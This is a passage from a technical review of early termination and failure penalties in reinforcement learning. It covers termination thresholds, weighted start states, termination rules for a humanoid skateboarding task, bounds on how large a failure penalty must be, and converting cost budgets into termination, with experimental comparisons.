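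The threshold can be strictest at the start of training because each episode begins at a random moment of the reference walk, which puts even an untrained character in a good posture. The character soon drifts away, the episode ends, and another begins. It therefore gets many short attempts close to the motion it should learn and spends little time elsewhere. As it improves, it stays close for longer, and the lower threshold then lets it practise correcting larger errors.

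Babadi and colleagues compared this schedule with no early termination and with fixed thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They trained three game characters (a four-legged wolf, an orc and a mech) five times under each rule. The falling threshold gave the best results on the orc and the mech, where the fixed threshold of 0.75 was unstable. On the wolf, it did no better than the fixed threshold of 0.75. Babadi and colleagues explain that a four-legged body stays up under almost any policy, even a random one, so the schedule has less to improve. This agrees with the result for the four-legged robot in Park and colleagues' table.

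A threshold on the reward is convenient because the designer has only one number to set. But the reward is a weighted sum, so good scores on the other terms can make up for one badly placed leg, and changing the weights also changes the failure condition. Ma and colleagues consider limits in metres and degrees easier to specify.

They kept their own bounds fixed during training. They saw no need for a schedule, because episodes end when the character leaves the bounds, so they are short at first and grow longer as the policy improves. For future work, they suggested adapting the bounds to the character's progress.

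Fahmi and colleagues change the rules in the opposite direction, switching termination rules on partway through training for their bicycle robot. The rules take effect after a set number of training rounds when the robot is learning to drive to a point, reach a pose or copy a full recorded motion. When it is learning manoeuvres that follow a rough guideline, the count of rounds starts only once it has succeeded in following the guideline.

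The two schedules are compatible because they suit different kinds of rule. The threshold in Babadi and colleagues' work aids learning by keeping the character near a motion already known to be good, and it doesn't matter if the finished character sometimes scores below 0.75. A limit on motor torque or landing force is a requirement for the finished robot, so the designer can postpone it but not drop it. If the limit applied from the start, nearly every attempt by a robot learning to jump might end before the robot learned anything from it.

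The implicit penalty for breaking a rule grows with the agent's skill, so a postponed rule takes effect with its penalty at nearly full strength. Value estimates learned before the change are also too high for any state that leads to a violation, and the algorithm has to correct them before the policy can adjust.

The finished bicycle robot succeeded in 94% of its jumps onto single tables and in 97% of its attempts at a sequence that combined getting up, jumping and flipping. With two tables in a row, its success rate fell to 67%. The system also relied on carefully designed rewards and a detailed model of the motors, among other parts, so these rates don't measure how much the timing of the termination rules contributed.

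### Where the next episode begins

After an episode ends early, the starting point of the next one determines what the robot practises. If a three-minute recording has a difficult spin 40 seconds in, and each episode starts at the beginning and ends at the first serious error, the robot repeatedly practises the first 40 seconds and rarely reaches the rest.

Random starting points fix this, but they spend as much time on easy walking as on the spin. Liao and colleagues therefore start more episodes near the places where the robot fails. They divide the recording into bins of one second and keep a running failure rate for each bin. The mistake that causes a failure usually comes a little earlier, so each bin also receives part of the failure rates of the bins that follow it. If r̄ is the smoothed failure rate and α is a number below 1, the weight of bin s is

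r̄ₛ + α r̄ₛ₊₁ + α² r̄ₛ₊₂ + …

over a fixed number of bins. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of starting there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recording has four bins with failure rates of 0, 0, 0.8 and 0, that α is 0.5, and that the sum covers three bins. The weights are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0. About 57% of episodes would start in the third bin, 29% in the second, 14% in the first and none in the fourth, so the robot might forget what it had learned in the fourth. Liao and colleagues guard against this by choosing some starts uniformly from the whole recording. If one start in ten is chosen this way, the fourth bin receives 2.5% of all starts.

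Ma and colleagues used a similar method, which starts more episodes from the parts of a motion where the character's average return is low. Compared with even sampling, it greatly improved learning on a dance with several full turns, helped with a backflip, and made little difference to a walk with a turn. So weighted starts are most useful for motions where most of the difficulty is in a few moments.

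The range of starting poses also affects how well the trained policy handles unexpected states. Early termination keeps some states out of the training data, and a narrow range of starts keeps out many more. Reda and colleagues trained a walker from almost identical starting poses, then tested it from joint angles drawn at random from 70% of their full range. It scored about 61, while a walker trained on that wider range scored about 1,256. From the usual starting poses, however, the second walker scored only about half as much as the first. A later section covers termination rules that allow recovery from a fall.

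### A task built out of failure conditions

A designer who has a recorded motion can measure failure as distance from it, but otherwise has to think of the ways a robot might earn the reward without doing the task and rule them out one at a time. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck, 2026) does this in simulation for the Booster K1, a small humanoid robot that had to keep one foot on a rolling board and push itself along with the other. The board was a flat transport trolley on four castors, so the robot could not steer by leaning as it would on a real skateboard.

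The largest term in the reward was for forward motion of the board. A robot could earn it by kicking the board along, at least for a while. It could also earn the rewards for good posture by simply standing on the board. Soenessardien and colleagues added a small penalty for standing idle, but relied mainly on these failure conditions:

| The episode ends if | Behaviour it rules out |
|---|---|
| The foot on the board moves more than 5 cm from its starting place on the deck | Sliding or lifting the foot that should stay planted |
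| Both feet are on the deck | Standing on the board |
| The robot and the board point more than 0.4 radians apart | Twisting |
| The trunk drops below 40 cm | Crouching or crawling |
| The robot is more than 70 cm from the board | Kicking the board away |
| The board has gone more than 1.4 m | Leaving the test area |
| The board tips by more than 60°, or the robot by more than 50° | Flipping the board or falling |
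| The robot turns faster than 8 radians per second | Spinning |

The 5 cm rule had the most effect early in training. The program records the foot's position on the board at the start of each episode and measures later movement relative to the board, so the foot can travel any distance as long as the board moves with it. A robot that kicks the board forward or steps off it breaks the rule almost at once. The robot must first learn to keep that foot still on the board before it can collect the reward for moving the board over a longer period.

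Early in training, most episodes ended because the foot had moved or the robot had twisted. Both kinds of failure then declined quickly. As the robot began to travel, the most common failure became the board leaving its permitted area, and more episodes lasted the full 20 seconds. Soenessardien and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. The rules never changed, but the robot had to satisfy the ones about its stance before the ones about distance could matter. The reward peaked after about 1,000 training rounds, while the robot was moving the board fast and often losing its footing, then dropped, and recovered as the stance became steady.

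They repeated the training three times, and all three policies learned to ride. On average the robot spent 97.6% of its time with one foot on the deck and the other beside the board and near the ground. The speeds differed a good deal:

| Run | Board speed (m/s) | Episode length (steps) | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.359 | 480 | 306 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 583 | 352 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 433 | 281 |

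The slowest policy, run 1, earned the most reward, but only because its episodes lasted longer. Its reward divided by episode length was about 0.60 per step, against 0.64 and 0.65 for the other two runs. The fastest policy ran out of space most often, which suggests a flaw in the rule limiting the board's travel. A robot that reaches the edge of the area has done what the designers wanted, yet its episode ends just as it would after a fall. If the training target counts no reward beyond that point, the rule implicitly penalizes riding fast. Treating the edge as a truncation, like a time limit, would remove that penalty. Three runs are too few to show that the rule slowed the robot down.

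The study also doesn't show which of the rules were necessary, because Soenessardien and colleagues did not remove them one by one. During development, they had the impression that the rules about the planted foot and about twisting mattered most. They started each run from a policy that could already walk, and did not test whether the robot could learn to ride without one.

The robot's style remained poor. It shuffled, lifting the pushing foot only slightly before setting it down again, and kept it near the ground about 92% of the time. Soenessardien and colleagues suspect that the cause was a reward term they had added for stability, which encourages the robot to keep that foot low. By their calculation, raising the foot to 10 cm lowers the reward by about 0.018 per step.

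Another part of the reward probably matters more. The robot receives a bonus for the correct stance, which requires the pushing foot to be less than 8 cm above the ground. If the program scales this bonus by the length of a time step, as it does the other terms with published formulas, lifting the foot higher reduces the reward by 0.1 per step, more than five times as much. The robot also loses its reward for moving its body forward, which it receives only in that stance. None of the failure conditions rules out shuffling, and stricter ones would not have produced a longer stride while the reward favored keeping the foot down.

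## How large an explicit failure penalty must be

Ending an episode takes away only the agent's future reward, and taking the risk can sometimes earn more than that. Suppose a simulated car earns between 0 and 1 per step depending on its speed, a crash ends the episode, and r_e is zero. In heavy traffic, careful driving earns 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of 5 at γ = 0.99. Driving at full speed earns 1 per step and leads to a crash after ten steps, for a discounted total of 9.6.

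The car gets a higher return by crashing, even though no reward is negative. With non-negative rewards, an agent gains nothing from ending the episode, but it may still choose a high-reward path that ends in failure. An explicit penalty of a little over 5 would make careful driving the better choice in this example, but a designer seldom knows what return careful driving will produce.

### A bound for the worst case

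In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate a penalty that is large enough even in the worst case. The designer specifies which states count as failures. A state is irrecoverable if the agent has not failed yet but will fail whatever it does, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. An action is unsafe if it leads to a failed or irrecoverable state.

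Suppose failure follows within H steps of any unsafe action. For the car, H depends on how long it takes to stop. Suppose also that a failed state is absorbing and gives a reward of −C on every step. (This C is a fixed number, not the continuation value C(s).) At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

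At worst, a safe action earns the minimum reward r_min forever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is worth more whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.106. The equivalent one-time penalty is C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6. Discounted over ten steps, that penalty is 9.6, equal to what the reckless car collected before its crash. With H = 100, C must exceed about 1.73, and the one-time penalty rises to about 173.

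The required penalty also depends on the discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, the one-time penalty must exceed these amounts:

| Discount factor | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.7 | 376,000 |
| 0.99 | 10.6 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 105 |

At γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away is discounted to almost nothing, so it has to be enormous to outweigh the rewards that come before it.

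Adding a constant to every reward also changes the required penalty. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the penalty for γ = 0.99 and H = 10 rises from 10.6 to about 111. If they lie between 1 and 2, the bound is negative, so the implicit penalty is already large enough, and the agent would avoid failure even if it received a reward of 89 for failing.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- Each action has a single, predictable result.
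- The designer knows r_min, r_max and H, or at least safe estimates of them.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and a safe action always remains available. The second part follows from the definition, since a state with no safe action would be irrecoverable.
- No time limit cuts the future short. If the training target treats a time limit as a real end, an agent close to the limit can take an unsafe action and finish before it fails.
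- The agent has found the optimal policy. The bound does not limit how often it fails while learning.

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm that learns to predict the results of actions, simulates ten steps at a time, and penalises the failures it predicts. It recalculates C as it encounters higher and lower rewards. They tested it on four simulated bodies, with five runs each. They removed the survival bonus from the standard tasks that had one, because it would already have discouraged falling. The algorithm achieved returns similar to or better than those of several safe-learning methods that don't predict ahead, with far fewer failures.

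A version with C = 0 learned about as efficiently but failed more often. Episodes ended on failure in both versions, so this comparison isolates the effect of the explicit penalty.

### Time to failure

Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for deterministic systems. If every doomed state leads to failure within a time T, there is a finite threshold p*. With any penalty above p*, the best policies are exactly those that earn the most reward without ever failing.

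For a system that runs in continuous time, the threshold is

p* = (Rτ − v)e^(T/τ) − Rτ.

Here τ measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is related to the discount factor by γ = e^(−1/τ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. R is the highest reward per unit of time in any doomed state, and v is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still avoid failure, if it then acts as well as it safely can. If the designer knows only the range of rewards, the worst case is R = r_max and v = r_min × τ. The formula then becomes the bound of Thomas and colleagues, with τ in place of 1/(1 − γ).

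Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per second anywhere on the shelf except at the far end, where the reward is 0. The far end is five seconds' drive from the ledge. If the robot drives over the ledge, it gains 1 per second while it falls, then hits the floor and breaks. For τ = 1 second, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Length of the fall | Penalty must exceed |
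|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.4 |
| 3 seconds | 39 |
| 5 seconds | 295 |

The threshold grows exponentially with T/τ, but making the agent more far-sighted by increasing τ doesn't always lower it, because the rewards on the shelf are negative. For a one-second fall, the threshold is 59 at τ = 0.2, 4.4 at τ = 1, and 5.4 at τ = 10.

A designer can often shorten the time to failure by choosing an earlier failure condition. If the episode ended as the robot crossed the ledge, a penalty of 1 would be enough. When one event inevitably leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier one. For a walking robot, this favours ending the episode at a tilt it can't recover from, rather than when its torso hits the ground.

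### Rewards that make the penalty larger

The reward function can also raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When they rewarded it only for resting at the right height, any penalty above zero was enough. When they then gave a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because the satellite could earn reward while passing through that height too fast to avoid failure.

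A different reward function subtracted 1 for moving fast and also penalized thruster use. It required a failure penalty of 136, because some satellites that could still be saved had to incur large losses before reaching safety. In general, positive rewards in doomed states and negative rewards in safe ones increase the penalty needed, while rewards of the opposite signs do not.

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) addresses both problems by changing the rewards. Its algorithm trains a second network to estimate the risk of failure, then reduces positive rewards as the risk rises and shrinks negative rewards as it falls. When the agent fails, the algorithm still applies the penalty from Thomas and colleagues' bound. In seven simulated robot tasks, it had considerably fewer failures than six other methods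 and higher or competitive returns.

### The Minmax penalty

Real robots slip, and their motors don't always carry out the policy's actions exactly. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for this randomness in tasks without discounting, where every episode eventually ends at a goal or a failure. It defines a policy as safe if no other policy has a lower probability of ending in failure, even if that probability isn't zero.

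Their Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe in this sense, whatever the task rewards are within a given range. The formula in the 2023 paper sets its size at

(r_max − r_min) × D/K,

or at −r_min if that is larger. D is the diameter, the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any starting state. K is the controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to that chance, leaving aside switches that make no difference. K is 1 if every action has a predictable result, and close to 0 if the outcome is mostly luck.

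Two policies can differ in total reward by at most about (r_max − r_min) × D. If switching to the safer policy reduces the chance of failure by K, it reduces the expected penalty by K times the penalty's size. The penalty therefore has to be at least (r_max − r_min) × D / K.

In a small example from the paper, the goal is two steps away, a failed state is one step away, and every step, including the step into failure, gives a reward of −1. Going to the goal gives a total of −2 and failing gives −1, so the agent fails. With rewards between −1 and 0, D = 2 and K = 1, the formula gives a penalty of 2, and any larger penalty makes the agent go to the goal. If the last step to the goal often leaves the agent where it was, the agent may need many attempts, each with a reward of −1, and the penalty must be larger to keep failure from being the better option.

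The 2023 paper presents the formula as exact. In a later poster, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) instead use diameter and controllability to bound the Minmax penalty. They state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

In practice, the agent estimates the penalty as it trains. It tracks the highest and lowest values its value function has produced. Each time it fails, it replaces the reward for that step with a penalty equal to the difference between them, or with the lowest reward seen so far if that is worse. If its value estimates have ranged from −3 to 4, the penalty is 7. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, use the same difference and point out that it adds no settings to tune.

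The estimate leaves out K, but penalties still tend to grow in random environments because accidental failures lower the value estimates. This feedback has no built-in limit. If the agent keeps reaching states where the next step is certain to fail, the value of those states approaches the penalty itself. The lowest recorded value then drops to that level, which makes the next penalty larger. The growth stops only when the agent learns to avoid such states.

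The first experiment in *ROSARL* used a grid with a goal and a pool of lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. Fixed penalties close to 0 led to policies that often ended in the lava, while those close to 5 slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When random actions were more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty, but it still failed more often because it started next to the lava.

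A harder test used a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals among obstacles. Any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared a standard algorithm, the same algorithm with the estimated penalty, and two methods that limit a separate cost, here to zero, over ten runs each. The estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. The other three methods earned higher returns through short, risky drives that often ended in a collision.

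The standard algorithm used a fixed penalty of only 1, so this comparison doesn't show whether estimating the penalty works better than choosing a larger one by hand.

### The cost of too large a penalty

A designer who is unsure of the threshold could in theory set the penalty far above it without changing the best policy, but the agent still has to learn that policy from limited data. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures, but the agents' returns rose more slowly.

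One problem with a large penalty is that it makes the average return harder to estimate. Suppose an agent fails in one episode out of 1,000. With a penalty of 100, failures add a standard deviation of about 3 to its return, and about ten episodes are enough to estimate the average to within about 1. With a penalty of 10,000, the standard deviation is about 316, and the same precision takes about 100,000 episodes. Most small batches of data contain no failures, and when one does, the penalty can outweigh everything else the agent has learned about the task. *CSPO* (2026) similarly warns that a large coefficient on the penalty for exceeding a cost budget can make policy updates noisier and behaviour overly conservative.

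The theory is also less reliable when a neural network estimates the values. Massiani and colleagues treat the value of each state as a separate number, so a huge penalty lowers the values of states where failure is unavoidable without changing those of safe states. A network uses the same weights for both, so lowering its estimate for a fall can also lower its estimate for a nearby posture from which the robot could recover. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this case.

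The penalty can also outweigh any reward the agent gets from acting. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties on an agent's intermediate actions, trained agents with a penalty and no reward for the final result. The agents stopped acting and had no successes in any run.

Penalties grow quickly when failures are ranked by severity. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the cost of an ordinary step by a fixed number for each level of severity. In a predictable environment, this multiplier is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid a bad region. With a step cost of 0.1 and a multiplier of 50, the penalties for the first three levels are 5, 250 and 12,500. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a single level, and acknowledge that this makes their agents very risk-averse and penalizes breaking a vase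 as heavily as hitting a baby.

For some algorithms, no finite penalty removes the risk completely. Soft actor-critic, on which Thomas and colleagues based their method, rewards the policy for varying its actions, so the policy always gives unsafe actions some probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that a large enough penalty can make this probability as small as the designer likes, but not zero. Above a finite threshold, however, the most likely action in each state is the same as if failure were forbidden. A designer can therefore train with the varied policy and then have the finished robot always take its most likely action.

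Rewarding variety in an agent's actions can also make it more cautious. Few actions are safe near a cliff, so a policy that avoids falling has little room to vary them there. In experiments by Massiani and colleagues, giving variety more weight made agents keep further from the edge, even when this meant a longer route. An agent may therefore be very cautious because of this weight, and reducing the penalty might not change that.

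If even a small chance of failure is unacceptable, the designer can restrict the actions directly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) adds a final layer to the policy that replaces a dangerous action with the closest one that still lets the robot retreat to safety. On two tasks, one with a simulated quadrotor drone, the method was safe in every test and outperformed every alternative tested. The safety guarantee requires accurate equations for how the robot moves and assumes no random disturbances.

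### When no policy is free of risk

Randomness undermines the simple bound because safe and unsafe actions no longer have clearly different results. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as unsafe if it leads to failure with probability p or more, however well the agent acts afterwards. They assume such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their bound on C then has qγᴴ − p in the denominator, and the argument works only if this is positive. But they note that q can't be larger than p, so the denominator is always negative and the extension gives no usable penalty.

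One action may have a risk just below p and another a risk just above it. Because the two risks are so close, even a large penalty may not outweigh a difference in reward.

The argument works if there is a clear gap between the two kinds of action. Suppose a safe action carries a total risk of at most ε, and an unsafe one leads to failure within H steps with a probability of at least q, where qγᴴ is larger than ε. For non-negative rewards and a penalty of the size considered here, the same reasoning gives

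C > [r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − ε)r_min] / (qγᴴ − ε).

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and q = 0.5, the one-time penalty must exceed about 124 if ε is 0.01, and about 1,050 if ε is 0.4. Without randomness, the threshold was 10.6. The required penalty grows as the gap narrows, just as the Minmax penalty grows as K shrinks.

If every policy carries some risk, a larger penalty can also change which policy is best. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery, with a 0.11% chance of a crash. Waiting at the dock earns nothing and has a 0.01% chance of a crash, because someone might knock the robot over. Delivering adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so the best policy is to deliver if the penalty is below 10,000 and to wait if it is above. Waiting is the safe policy by the definition in *ROSARL*, even though it makes the robot useless.

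The designer therefore has to decide how bad a crash is in the same units as the reward. If a crash does as much harm as losing 500 deliveries, the penalty should be 5,000, and the robot should deliver. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm performance when random disturbances can cause failure from any state.

Raising the penalty without limit doesn't solve the problem. *The Weakest Link* (2026) analyses a penalty that grows towards infinity and notes that its guarantee fails if no policy can satisfy the constraint. Every policy then has a return of minus infinity, so the returns can't be used to rank the policies.

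If a designer instead starts from an acceptable level of risk, there may be no penalty that reliably produces it, as Massiani and colleagues show with a small example. An agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or take a risky action that gives a reward of 1 on the next step and the penalty one step after that. With γ = 0.1 and the risk limit they chose, the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. But the agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose 10%.

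## Replacing a cost budget by termination

A designer who can't find a penalty that produces the right level of risk can state the limit directly, as the cost budget of a CMDP. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) enforces this budget by ending an episode when its total cost exceeds the budget. The resulting problem, an early-terminated MDP (ET-MDP), has no separate constraint, so a designer can train the agent with any ordinary learning algorithm.

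### The conversion and its proof

The state includes one extra number, B, the cost the agent has accumulated so far in the episode. While B is at most the budget d, the agent moves and earns reward as in the original problem. Once B exceeds d, the agent enters an absorbing state and receives the termination reward r_e. For example, if a walker may spend up to ten time steps on the ground, the episode ends on the eleventh.

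The state must include B because the walker's posture alone no longer determines whether the episode continues. For the same posture, the episode continues on the walker's third time step on the ground but ends on its eleventh.

Sun and colleagues prove that the conversion preserves the best policy if r_e is low enough. They assume deterministic dynamics, so a policy that always takes the same action in the same state produces a single sequence of states from a given start. That sequence either stays within the budget or breaks it. If it stays within the budget, the ending never happens, and the policy has the same return in both problems. If it breaks the budget at step h, its return in the ET-MDP is

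r₁ + r₂ + … + r_h + r_e.

Lowering r_e reduces the return of every policy that breaks the budget and leaves all other returns unchanged. If at least one policy can stay within the budget, then for a low enough r_e the best such policy has a higher return than every policy that breaks the budget. This best policy also solves the original problem.

The proof doesn't specify how low r_e must be, but with rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of H steps, any value below −H is low enough (below −1,000 for a 1,000-step episode). This is because a policy that breaks the budget collects at most H before termination, and a policy that obeys it collects at least 0. This rough bound is often much larger in magnitude than those in the previous section, which count only the steps between an unsafe action and the failure. Sun and colleagues used −10 in their mazes and −1 in their other tasks. These values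 may still have been sufficient, since few policies earn the maximum reward at every step until they break the budget, but the worst-case argument doesn't guarantee it.

Leaving out r_e can encourage the behaviour that the budget is meant to prevent. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) point out that an earlier framework gives the agent an incentive to take unsafe actions, because it ends the episode when the agent exceeds its budget but lets the agent keep the reward it has already earned.

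### Loose and tight constraints

How much r_e matters depends on whether the constraint changes the best policy. Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best policy without it already obeys it, and tight if that policy breaks it. A rule against falling is usually loose for a walker that earns reward for forward speed, because the fastest walkers stay upright. A rule against touching lava is tight when the lava lies across the shortest route to a goal, because an agent without the rule would go straight through.

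If the constraint is loose and rewards are non-negative, r_e can be zero, because ending an episode only removes reward. If the constraint is tight, r_e has to outweigh any extra reward the agent can earn before the episode ends, as with the speeding car in the previous section.

### A limit on every episode or on the average

The proof covers a limit on the cost of each episode, but a CMDP limits the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the standard constraint doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the budget. The two limits can differ unless the starting state is fixed and both the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, in which case only one run is possible.

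Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 10 and can take a shortcut that has a cost of 0 three times out of four and 20 otherwise. The average cost is 5, so the CMDP allows the shortcut. The ET-MDP ends one in four shortcut episodes for exceeding the budget. If r_e is low enough, the robot takes the long way round. This policy still satisfies the CMDP, since a policy that stays within the budget in every episode also does so on average, but it may earn less reward than the CMDP allows. If r_e is only slightly negative, the robot may still take the shortcut, even though some episodes end early.

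Some runs can also be very unsafe even when the average cost is within budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum with a cost budget of 40. Agents trained with two standard CMDP methods met the budget on average by prioritizing the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In some runs, these agents behaved much like an agent trained without a constraint.

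Sootla and colleagues propose a method that resembles an ET-MDP and allows for random dynamics. It adds the remaining budget to the state, but when the budget runs out, the episode continues and the agent receives a fixed penalty on every step. In the limit of an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1, if some policy can. On a single pendulum, every test run stayed within the budget. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded it, and a few others performed so poorly that they lowered the average reward.

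They also tested hiding the remaining budget from the agent. On the double pendulum, the agent then left much of its budget unused and performed the task considerably worse. On the single pendulum, where every test started from nearly the same position, hiding the budget made little difference, because the agent had always used about the same amount by any given point in a run.

McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy without access to its accumulated cost can be arbitrarily worse than one with access. For example, suppose the budget is 1, the first step costs either 0 or 1 at random, and an optional action on the second step costs 1 and earns a reward of 10. An agent that knows its accumulated cost can take the action whenever the first step cost 0, but an agent that doesn't know it can never take the action safely. In their proof, Sun and colleagues compare only policies that ignore B, but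 they recommend giving the agent its remaining budget and time in tasks that allow some cost.

Removing the constraint doesn't necessarily make the problem easier to solve. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy under a limit on every episode is NP-hard, even with one state and two actions, because such a task can encode the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Each step offers an item, the reward is its value, the cost is its weight, and the budget is the bag's weight limit. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that obeys them all is NP-hard. An ET-MDP can be hard to solve because B can take an enormous number of values unless the costs are simple numbers.

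Some designers want to limit the probability of failure instead of the cost. A CMDP can do this if each unsafe step costs 1, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the average number of unsafe steps (*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). A budget of 0.05 therefore ensures that at most 5% of episodes contain a failure. But this can be much stricter than the designer intended. A robot that fails in only 1% of episodes exceeds the budget if it stays in an unsafe state for 100 steps each time, because its average cost is then 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that limiting accumulated cost can guarantee a limit on probability, but that the two aren't equivalent. Ending the episode at the first unsafe step removes the difference, because each episode then costs either 0 or 1 and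 the average cost equals the probability of failure.

### How much learning termination could save

Early termination can also reduce the number of states an agent has to learn about. Sun and colleagues calculate this effect for a deterministic task in which entering any forbidden state exceeds the budget and the agent can never leave the forbidden region. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with one that follows the best policy from the start.

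Let |S| be the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. The ET-MDP replaces all the forbidden states with a single absorbing state, which leaves |S| − |S_c| + 1. In deterministic tasks, the worst-case regret of the best possible algorithm is proportional to the number of states. The regret in the original problem is therefore larger than in the ET-MDP by a factor of at least

|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1).

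With 100 states, 40 of them forbidden, the factor is 100/61, or about 1.64. With 90 forbidden states it is about 9.1, and with 10 it is only 1.1. The calculation leaves out the further saving from shorter episodes.

The factor compares worst cases and doesn't predict how much faster an agent will learn a particular task. The worst case for the original problem comes from a task whose constraint is so loose that every policy obeys it, while the ET-MDP figure assumes a task with many forbidden states. The calculation also doesn't cover costly regions that an agent can leave, such as a patch of rough ground.

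### Termination or a better learner?

Sun and colleagues tested their method in a maze 16 units wide, where an agent had to get from the centre to the middle of the right-hand edge without touching lava. The agent earned 30 for each step at the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasted at most 32 steps. An agent that wandered for a full episode without finding the goal lost 3.2, so if r_e had been zero, it would have done better to step into the lava at once. They set r_e to −10, which made stepping into the lava worse than wandering.

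They compared four learners. TD3 is off-policy, meaning it reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. Their own learner, Context TD3, adds a recurrent neural network that summarises the last few states, actions and rewards. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep each policy update within the cost budget, and PPO-Lagrangian applies the Lagrangian method to PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. Both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are on-policy, so they learn only from the current policy's experience.

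| Learner | Successes in the easy maze | Successes in the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Context TD3 with termination | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Plain TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |

Context TD3 clearly did best, but the result doesn't show that termination was the reason. It differs from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in three ways: it ends episodes, reuses old experience, and has a recurrent network. Plain TD3 also reuses old experience, and Sun and colleagues present it as an ordinary algorithm that struggles in an ET-MDP. If plain TD3 was trained with the same termination rule, the recurrent network accounts for the whole difference between its 2 successes in the easy maze and Context TD3's 10.

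The recurrent network also helps in tasks without constraints. Context TD3 outperformed plain TD3 in 13 of 16 standard control tasks, so some of its advantage does not come from termination. A later version of the work, *Constrained MDPs can be Solved by Early-Termination with Recurrent Models*, presents the recurrent off-policy learner as part of the method.

The locomotion experiments give better evidence for the effect of termination itself, because Sun and colleagues switched it on and off for the same learners. They trained a hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid to move forward, and removed the survival bonus during training to compare rewards with and without termination fairly. Both plain TD3 and Context TD3 learned to move with termination, and neither did without it. The constraint here is loose, so termination helped the agents find a good policy without changing which policy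 was best. As with other on-off comparisons, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the loss of future reward and how much from keeping fallen states out of the data.

Another test of termination without the recurrent network comes from Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. They combined early termination with TRPO, an ordinary on-policy algorithm, and also ran TRPO with the Lagrangian method. The budget was 25 in each task, and these were the average rewards:

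| Task | TRPO with termination | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged Ant with a speed limit | 3,053 | 3,042 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 2,556 | 2,885 |
| Car driving to goals among hazards | 22.1 | 27.0 |

Termination did about as well as the Lagrangian method on the Ant and worse on the car, though the Lagrangian method slightly exceeded its budget on the car, with an average cost of 26.8. On HalfCheetah, termination earned less reward on average, but the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of its results. When both methods use the same underlying algorithm, the large advantage that Sun and colleagues reported for termination doesn't appear.

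Some of the agents that Ji and colleagues trained with termination had an average cost of exactly 25.00, which they explain is where the episode stops. If no episode went past 25, the average could equal 25 only if every test episode reached it. These agents had therefore not learned to stay within the budget, and termination kept their recorded cost from rising further. The incentive that McMahan and Zhu describe would produce this behaviour if r_e were too weak. A designer who evaluates such an agent should also test it with termination switched off, to find out how much cost it would incur.

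### Limited state visitation

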